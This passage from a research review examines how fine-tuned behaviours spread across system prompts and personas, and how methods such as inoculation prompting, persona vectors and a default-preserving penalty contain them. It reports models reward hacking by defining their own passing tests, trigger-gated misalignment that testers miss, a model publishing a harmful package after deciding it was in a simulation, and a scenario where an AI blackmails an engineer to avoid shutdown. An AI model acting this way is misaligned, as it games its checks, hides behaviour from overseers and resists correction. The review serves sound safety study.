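
Every training example included a session number, which is easy to recognise, so the model could have learned to misbehave only when the number was present. But a session number has nothing to do with the assistant's character, so the model presumably stayed close to its default persona. The homunculus prompt confined the misbehaviour better, though far from completely.

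### System prompts and the start of the answer

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce the new behaviour. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's activations on the same text. If the new behaviour then becomes less common, the replaced activations were helping to produce it.

The researchers patched one layer at a time, either across the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn, or at the assistant header. The header consists of the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are identical in every conversation. In models whose goblin habit stayed narrow, patching the system-prompt positions greatly reduced the habit, while patching the header did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant, whose habit spread widely, showed the opposite pattern.

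For reward hacking, the header mattered more in most models. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, patching the header at a single middle layer lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. For both behaviours, models with narrower behaviour depended more on the system-prompt positions and less on the header.

A change could plausibly become general this way, since every conversation contains the header. This also fits OpenAI's earlier finding that a helpful-assistant pattern in GPT-4o is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. However, part of the result is true by definition, because a model that behaves the same way under every prompt cannot depend much on what the prompt contains. Patching locates the change, but it does not show whether the header holds a persona or only a habit of starting answers in a certain way.

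### Moving a context closer to the default

Prompts far from the default may also differ from other prompts in some other way, and that difference could produce a correlation. To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues trained models in two stages. In one set of experiments, they first taught a model a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained it again under a different prompt. The first stage made the later training spread further in every combination of behaviours they tried. For example, the narrowness of flattery training fell from 20.7 to 7.4 when goblin training came first.

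The drop was largest when both stages taught the same behaviour, but that comparison needs care because the first stage had already spread the behaviour. The two effects can be separated using the goblin rates. Training only the second stage, under another prompt, left the rate elsewhere at 0.4%. Training only the first stage, with no system prompt, gave a rate of 46.4% under those other prompts, and adding the second stage raised it to 68.0%. The second stage therefore added 21.6 points in contexts where it had almost no effect on its own.

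In another set of experiments, the researchers deliberately changed the distance between the mentor prompt and the default. In the first stage, they had a model answer 8,000 pieces of web text with no system prompt, then trained it to give the same answers under the Nerdy-style mentor prompt. In the second stage, they taught it one of the target behaviours under the mentor prompt. For comparison, they trained other models in the first stage to answer the mentor prompt as they would answer a different role. In a further control, the first stage used two roles other than the mentor. The table gives the distance after the first stage and the narrowness of each behaviour after the second.

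| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Flattery | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers as the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers as an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor answers as an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor answers as a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo answers as an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

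The reward hacking results support the theory most clearly. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 when the mentor prompt moved close to the default, fell less when the prompt moved only part of the way, and did not fall in the control. A value of −0.1 means the model cheated about equally often under every prompt. Training a prompt to match the default reduced narrowness in all nine combinations of three prompts and three behaviours.

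The other behaviours fit less well. Flattery became much less narrow even in the control, where the distance hardly changed, so additional training must have some effect of its own. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell by only 17%, even though the mentor prompt lost 94% of its distance from the default.

The successful cases also have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to respond to the mentor prompt as if there were no prompt has in effect learned to ignore it, so anything it then learns under that prompt will also appear without it. This explanation assumes only that training spreads between inputs the model treats alike, as Li and colleagues found for subjects, and doesn't require a hierarchy. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher could check whether distance from the default predicts narrowness better than average distance from the test prompts does.

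### What the personas share

If the default persona underlies all the others, some of its internal representations should remain in use when the model plays another role. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this for preferences. They offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which task it chose to complete. They then used data from only the default persona to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's activations how much the model favours a task.

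The probe also worked for six other personas, even when their preferences were very different. An evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that could detect only the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. Instead, its estimates correlated weakly but positively (0.24) with the evil persona's own preferences. The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six personas, swapping which task received the addition and which the subtraction changed the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

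The personas represent preferences in partly the same way, but they do not share the Assistant's preferences. This overlap isn't specific to the Assistant, since a probe trained on any of the seven personas predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a single set of preferences underlies all the personas.

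These results support part of the Persona Hierarchy Model. If many personas share the same machinery, training that alters it under one prompt can change how all of them behave. But this could happen even if the default persona were just one of several that share it. Preferences may also work differently from habits such as mentioning goblins.

### When contexts stay separate

Contrasting examples in the training data, like distance from the default, can keep a behaviour narrow. In the experiments with a single training prompt, every example showed the behaviour, so nothing taught the model where it should stop. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But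 when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

They found the same pattern with insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. A small amount of contrasting data can therefore confine most of a behaviour to its training context. The persona a prompt elicits may matter most when the training data contain no such contrast.

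The forum post *RL creates split personas* applies a similar argument to long reinforcement learning. It suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in one environment teaches it that cheating is acceptable both in general and in situations like that one. Training in other environments would cancel much of the general lesson but leave part of the specific one, so the model would behave well in most settings and cheat in some.

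The post gives a possible example from a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real internet. The model had noted that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The author argues that if training rewards attacks in simulated settings and never rewards stopping because a setting looks real, a model may learn to believe that any such setting is simulated. The post offers no new experiments, and its author calls the idea far from proven.

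Although the goblin habit spread, it also fits this argument. Ordinary training punishes cheating in many environments, but it probably did little to discourage an occasional mention of goblins before OpenAI found the problem. The model would then have kept the general habit of mentioning them.

It can also be hard to know which context a model has learned. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, collected cases where superficial features of a request triggered behaviour meant for another kind of request. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, the model treated the message as a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. GPT-5.1 wrote a program in response to a list of plain sentences about what to do in different weather, apparently because so many of them began with "if". Murray and colleagues traced many such errors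 in the open model Tülu 3 to patterns in the fine-tuning data.

OpenAI's models could similarly have learned to associate creatures with playful or technical conversation rather than with the exact wording of the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins while testing it in Codex, a coding tool. If goblins became more common only in playful or technical conversations, the model would have treated too wide a range of conversations as Nerdy, without changing its default everywhere. OpenAI's overall rates can't show whether this happened, but separate rates for coding, cookery and legal questions might.

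### How well the theory fits the goblins

Zhao and colleagues used part of the same prompt in their goblin experiment, though they did not study OpenAI's models. The effect of goblin training under the mentor prompt stayed very narrow, at 61.9 points. This is consistent with goblins being concentrated under Nerdy in ChatGPT, but it does not by itself explain why they also increased elsewhere, which is what puzzled OpenAI.

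Part of the difficulty is that narrowness is a difference between rates. In the invented example where both rates rose tenfold, narrowness would increase from about 0.1 to about 1 percentage point, so the habit would count as more specific to Nerdy even though it had become ten times as common everywhere else. A rate of 0.4% under other prompts also looks like almost perfect confinement in an experiment, but users of a popular chatbot would notice a goblin in one of every 250 answers.

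The two-stage experiments may more closely resemble what happened. If OpenAI reused goblin-filled answers without the Nerdy prompt, its models would have picked up some of the habit even without that prompt, and later rewards under Nerdy could then have spread it further. But the small models learned from examples that all contained the word "goblin", whereas OpenAI's reward was for a playful style and favoured goblins only by accident. Nobody has repeated the two-stage experiment with such a reward.

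GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning the creatures is easier to explain. Its fine-tuning data already contained such mentions, so the model could have learned the habit directly from them, even if it hadn't spread from the Nerdy prompt during GPT-5.5's own training.

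## Holding the default in place during training

If behaviour spreads from one system prompt to others because training alters a shared default, keeping that default fixed during training should stop the spread. Zhao and colleagues' persona-preserving regularization (PPR) applies this idea by penalising a model for changing how it answers without a system prompt. Other methods change the training prompt or the model's activations. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* found that unsafe advice spreads less readily when training updates only the later layers.

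### A penalty outside the training context

The objective in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the training prompt, so it ignores what the model does under any other prompt. PPR adds a term for the default context:

L(θ) = −average of ln f_θ(y | s, x) + average of KL(f₀(· | ∅, x) ‖ f_θ(· | ∅, x))

Here x is a user's question, y is the answer in the training example, s is the training prompt and ∅ means no system prompt. f_θ is the model being trained, and f₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The first term is the usual error on the training examples. The second term is zero as long as the model keeps its original answers when it has no system prompt.

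The ordinary KL penalty compares the same two models under the training prompt, where the developer wants the model to change. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers under that prompt, and the developer wants 60%. If we sort answers only by whether they mention goblins, the ordinary penalty for learning this is 2.09 (before multiplying by its weight), while PPR adds no penalty. But if the share of answers that mention goblins also rises from 1% to 40% without the prompt, PPR adds a penalty of 0.46.

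A developer can get nearly the same effect without computing a KL divergence by saving some of the original model's answers and mixing them into the training data, a method known as replay. Here the original model comes first in the divergence, so the divergence is the average of ln f₀(y) minus the average of ln f_θ(y), both taken over the original model's own answers. Training can't change the first average, so it can reduce the divergence only by making those answers more probable, which is what supervised fine-tuning on them does.

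Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on models that learned to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests. They used the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", under which both habits spread widely. Each cell in the table gives the rate under the training prompt, then the average rate under other prompts.

| Model and behaviour | No protection | PPR | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0%, 39.4% | 61.0%, 4.5% | 62.7%, 4.0% |
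| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0%, 69.5% | 74.2%, 10.7% | 85.1%, 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, goblins | 60.1%, 50.5% | 64.0%, 6.1% | 64.7%, 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking | 87.9%, 87.1% | 86.7%, 24.5% | 86.7%, 25.0% |

PPR raised the narrowness of the goblin habit in Qwen3-4B to 56.5 points. It was less effective against reward hacking in Llama, which still cheated in about a quarter of its answers under other prompts.

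The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also limited the habits when the model played roles such as a noir detective or a merchant. The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts this, though a contrast between training contexts can also keep a behaviour narrow without a shared default.

### When the model discovers the cheat itself

In reinforcement learning, a model has no examples to copy and may discover a cheat on its own. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which the model could define itself, so an empty test earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. The setting comes from *Steering RL Training*, which found that the model almost never tried this at first but discovered it after about 80 to 100 training steps.

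For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.05 and used the usual order for the divergence, with the current model first. This order penalises a newly discovered exploit more heavily than the reverse order does. In the goblin example, a rise from 1% to 40% would give a divergence of 1.18 instead of 0.46.

The table gives results on new problems, averaged over three training runs. An answer counts as cheating if it defines its own passing test and its solution is wrong.

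| Training | Correct, training prompt | Cheating, training prompt | Correct, no system prompt | Cheating, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| With the ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| With PPR | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

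Both penalties stopped the cheating. Under the training prompt, PPR kept 6.2 of the 7.4 points of accuracy that reinforcement learning had added, while the ordinary penalty kept 2.7. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The test had 150 problems, so the gap of 3.5 points between the two methods is about five problems, and PPR's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across runs. The ordinary penalty might also have kept more accuracy with a weight lower than the 0.05 used.

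PPR stopped the cheating without careful tuning. At weights from 0.01 to 1, the cheating rate was at most 0.7% unless the prompt explained the loophole and told the model to use it. With that prompt and the lowest weight, the rate was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

Surprisingly, PPR stopped the cheating under the training prompt, where the penalty does not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the exploit less likely in every context, so the model rarely tries it and the reward has few chances to reinforce it. If so, PPR may be less effective against a cheat that a model already uses often.

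### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting keeps the training objective but changes the training prompt to ask for the behaviour the developer doesn't want the model to learn. Two groups developed it independently and published papers in October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English without the prompt, though still often in capitals.

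Tan and colleagues attribute this to surprise, because training changes a model most when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives it. That factor is 0.99 for a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 if the prompt has already raised the probability to 0.95, which leaves the model little to learn about speaking Spanish. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

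Researchers tested this explanation with invented associations. They first taught a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after this training, so a prompt has to bring out a behaviour to protect against it.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code or reward hacking. The same prompt worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which contains nothing harmful. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when tested without the prompt, so the method limited how far the behaviour spread but did not remove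 it from the original task.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation on four other unwanted behaviours: passing only the visible test in a coding problem, praising a user's mathematics whether or not it is right, relying on an accidental pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies. With suitable prompts, inoculation reduced all four. In most of their tests, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were also better at keeping the model from learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts before training on any of them.

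The wording can matter a great deal, however. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour.

### Why inoculation did poorly against the faulty grader

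Neither group tested reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did in November 2025, using the company's production training environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation in those tests reduced the broad misalignment that follows from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, cheated on an arithmetic task nearly every time during inoculated training, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the added sentence.

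In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the inoculated model cheated in 42.7% of its answers under the programming prompt that the other methods used in training, and in 23.3% with no system prompt. *Steering RL Training* had found the same problem. The model rarely cheated in some inoculated runs and almost always cheated in others, and the prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced accuracy the most.

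The Anthropic result does not contradict these findings, because it tested whether cheating made a model misaligned on other tasks, while Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself. A model can keep cheating on programming problems without becoming hostile, much as Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code.

The grader probably explains the low accuracy. The inoculation prompt described the loophole and told the model to use it, and doing so earned full reward, so training did little to encourage solving the problems. The cheating is harder to explain. Inoculation should work best when the prompt already produces the behaviour. If this prompt did not make the untrained model cheat most of the time, training had to teach the exploit, and the cheating could then generalise beyond that prompt. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points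 without a system prompt. The comparison used only one inoculation prompt, so it is poor evidence of how well the best one would have done.

### Adding the trait to the activations

A similar method works on activations instead of words. In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find the vector for malice, researchers have a model answer the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one, average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract:

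e = average activations (evil answers) − average activations (helpful answers)

A developer can subtract this vector from a finished model's activations as it writes, to reduce malice. To prevent malice from developing in the first place, the developer can add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation. Suppose the training examples are easiest to fit when the activations move 4 units along the vector. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply those 4 units. If the software already adds 4 units, the weights don't have to supply them, and the model returns to normal when the software stops. If the software adds 6, training may make the weights subtract 2. Activation capping, in contrast, has to stay in place whenever people use the model.

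In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi used the method to teach Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about recent events. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to invent others. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model invent facts more often. With preventative steering, the rate of invention returned to its original level and accuracy was 79%. Steering the model after training to reach the same rate of invention reduced accuracy to 37%.

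In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker suppression. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught the models to make things up. Even with the strongest steering, the trait scores were 70% or higher, and Llama 3.1 8B's was 94.6%. One reason may be that this data taught the trait directly, while Chen and Arditi's facts were true. Another may be that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them.

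Stronger steering against invention also reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one standard test, from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 91% to 6% in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Much of this drop may only reverse damage from the fine-tuning data, which seems to have made the models less likely to refuse. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed all of these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

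### What each method stops a model from learning

A method could protect the default by preventing the model from learning much, so Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured both protection and learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then tested it on general questions and on the subject it had learned. They also gave it algebra problems in which symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The first two columns of the table show averages over the four harmful datasets, and the third shows the average over three versions of the swapped algebra. The last column shows the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics after reinforcement learning.

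| Protection | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Swapped algebra correct | School maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Replay of the original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | not tested | not tested |
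| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | not tested |

A high figure in the second column is good because it means the model could still learn what was in its training data. The ordinary KL penalty prevented misalignment on general questions, but the model learned almost none of the swapped algebra. The original model gives the new answers a very low probability, so learning them incurs a large penalty. The penalty did not interfere in this way when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. How much the penalty interferes with learning therefore depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does.

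*Objective Matters* (2026) also finds that a KL penalty holds the default in place. Llama 3.1 8B's persona barely changed after training on school mathematics with the penalty, while inoculated models changed about as much as ordinarily trained ones. But most of the changes in ordinary training were too small to distinguish from chance, so the penalty had little to prevent.

Preventative steering was the most effective method on general questions, but it stopped reinforcement learning from working. The smaller model solved 66.3% of the mathematics problems before training and fewer after training with malice steering. A weaker setting left accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.0%. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and under strong steering it may write too few good ones. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering in reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to vary the answers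 a model tries while it learns a chosen behaviour.

Mixing in ordinary examples gave the best overall results. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which a well-behaved model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did, left out refusals, and added the rest to the training data at a rate of 5%. Replay also worked well, though less so after training on medical advice, when 4.9% of answers to general questions were misaligned. Inoculation was more effective in a model with 32 billion weights than in this one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests why it can fail, reporting that inoculation prompts often don't bring out misaligned behaviour before training, perhaps because models refuse to play an evil assistant. If the surprise explanation is right, such a prompt would offer little protection.

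### Keeping the faults of the default

A penalty tied to a model's original behaviour also protects the faults in that behaviour. If a model flatters users by default, PPR makes the flattery harder to train away. A penalty tied to an earlier model's default might have kept the Nerdy reward from spreading mentions of goblins. But GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data already mentioned goblins often, so a penalty tied to a copy made after that fine-tuning would have preserved the habit.

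The objection is less serious for inoculation and preventative steering, which target a named trait and leave the rest of the default free to change. But the developer has to know the trait in advance, and nobody at OpenAI would have predicted the need to inoculate a model against raccoons. PPR can block a side effect that no one has predicted, but it can also block improvements. Developers can reduce this problem by correcting known faults before they make the reference copy and by keeping the penalty's weight low.

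### Behaviour that testers do not see

A method that confines a behaviour to one context can make a model look safer than it is. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with deliberate triggers show that PPR can make misbehaviour rare when the trigger is absent but leave it about as common as it would be without PPR when the trigger is present. Researchers who tested such a model only without the trigger would miss most of the misbehaviour.

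Inoculation has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When they asked the model its name in the format of those examples, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models never or almost never gave that answer without a system prompt, but gave it nearly every time with the training prompt. Some also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

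Innocent prompts can bring the behaviour back too. Models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while models trained on secure code did not. Framing insecure code as educational had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions resembled the training requests.

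Later training on good examples makes misaligned answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

Inoculation leaves less hidden behaviour when models train on answers they wrote themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under the same prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on written reasoning also reduced the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1, perhaps because the reasoning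 gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer.

Testers could also search for hidden behaviour more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to bring the behaviour back are the ones with activations closest to the inoculation prompt's, and that similarity in activations predicts this better than similarity in wording. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt could use it to choose which prompts to test, but an outside tester may not know it.

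Other researchers have tried to leave fewer triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples to the inoculated ones, which narrows the range of prompts that bring the behaviour back. Another proposal is to put a password in the inoculation prompt, so that the developer can block the password once the model is in use.

### Evidence from large models

Inoculation prompting has the most evidence from large models. Anthropic has used it in production, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites the company's risk reports as describing its use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden behaviour in large models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but only after supervised fine-tuning, not after full reinforcement learning with inoculation. How much hidden behaviour remains after production training is therefore still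 unknown.

Kaczér and colleagues tested the ordinary KL penalty and preventative steering against emergent misalignment in models with up to 32 billion weights, but their reinforcement learning experiment used a model with only 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues tested PPR on models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and used reinforcement learning only on the smaller one. During reinforcement learning, PPR also needs extra answers without a system prompt throughout training, which would add to the computation needed for a long run on a large model.

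## Telling a model what its default is

The penalties in the previous section keep a model near its old behaviour without anyone having to describe it. A developer can also describe the default in words. The description can go in the prompt, in documents the model is trained on, or in a written standard that people or other models follow when they write and grade training answers. Many experiments show that such descriptions change what a model does, but fewer test whether they keep it from changing again later.

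### Instructions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they added a safety prompt telling the model to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. A prompt telling the original model to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate to 76.1%, compared with 100% after fine-tuning.

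Some of the drop to 26.2% may have come from having any system prompt at all, since the fine-tuning examples had none. The comparison did not include a neutral system prompt to test this.

An instruction had even less effect on a habit learned through reinforcement learning. After Qwen3-4B learned to cheat the faulty grader in its programming problems, it cheated in 53.6% of its answers under a prompt that explicitly forbade this, about as often as under the training prompt. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen's developer had already trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the safety prompt could restore that habit. The model had almost never exploited the grader before reinforcement learning, so it had no earlier habit of refusing to do so for a prompt to restore.

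GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex contained an instruction of this kind, which told the model not to mention goblins. For users who wanted the goblins back, OpenAI also published a command that deletes every line mentioning them from the instructions and then starts Codex. The habit was therefore still in the weights, and the prompt only suppressed it. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the instruction worked. Like inoculation, it could address only a fault that somebody had already noticed.

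### Documents that describe the model

Training on a description puts the information into the weights, so the prompt no longer has to include it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this idea. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then told the model to answer an English question as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German.

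Fine-tuning on 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot had no clear effect. Fine-tuning on 300 different paraphrases increased how often the model did the right task from 2% to 17%, averaged over the seven chatbots. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them.

Berglund and colleagues also tested how such a description affects reinforcement learning. They asked a small Llama model for film reviews and gave it up to 1 point for a positive tone, plus 10 points for writing in German. A model trained on text about Pangolin soon learned to answer in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model without that training never learned to do so. But the first model then tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots too. The description had helped the model find the behaviour,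 but it no longer determined when the behaviour appeared once the reward had reinforced it.

Pretraining data is full of descriptions of AI systems, many of them from science fiction. To test how much these descriptions affect a model's behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). They tested the models on thousands of situations in which an AI assistant has two options, one of them misaligned. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to its own. For most of the situations, the researchers generated documents about AIs that faced similar choices and chose well, or chose badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data of the models that received them. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned option.

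| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through post-training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the post-trained model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after the same post-training, so a model does not simply inherit whatever its data portrays.

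Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, but these models were too weak for more realistic tests. Tice and colleagues also tested stability directly by fine-tuning the models on narrow harmful data, and the good portrayals in the extra documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### How early, and in whose voice

Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage to starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment gave the view of an assistant that follows a written constitution. One model saw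 the comments from the beginning of pretraining, and another saw the same comments only near the end.

The early models chose the risky option less often on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The difference was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for models with 3 billion weights trained on five times as much data. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The late comments were enough to make models resist prompts designed to get round safety training.

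The two studies' results on timing disagree, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. The first used documents that described AIs from outside and matched most of the test questions. The second used comments that were written in the assistant's voice and did not target the dilemmas.

The comments worked well only when post-training matched them. Minder and colleagues normally used post-training answers written to fit the same constitution. When they used the original datasets' answers instead, the benefits shrank. In terms of the persona selection model, pretraining had made the character available, but the post-training examples still had to show that this character was the Assistant.

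### Reciting and following

Anthropic has trained its commercial models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a fictional scenario in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

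A model could learn to recite a constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different sets of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, so they had learned more than its wording. But a model can evidently describe what Claude would do without fully applying that description to itself. How well the models' answers fitted the constitution depended on whether the question was "what does Claude think" or "what do you think", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

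*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to direct questions on those subjects, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on conversations in which someone states political beliefs did change behaviour on a practical task. The result for documents need not conflict with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's documents were about Claude, the character the model plays, rather than about the outside world.

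A model's description of its own character is weak evidence, whether the description is favourable or not. Some of the models that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data still produced descriptions of themselves as well behaved.

### Defaults in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the standards they train their models towards. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, apply whatever a developer or user asks for. Most other rules are defaults, which OpenAI describes as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

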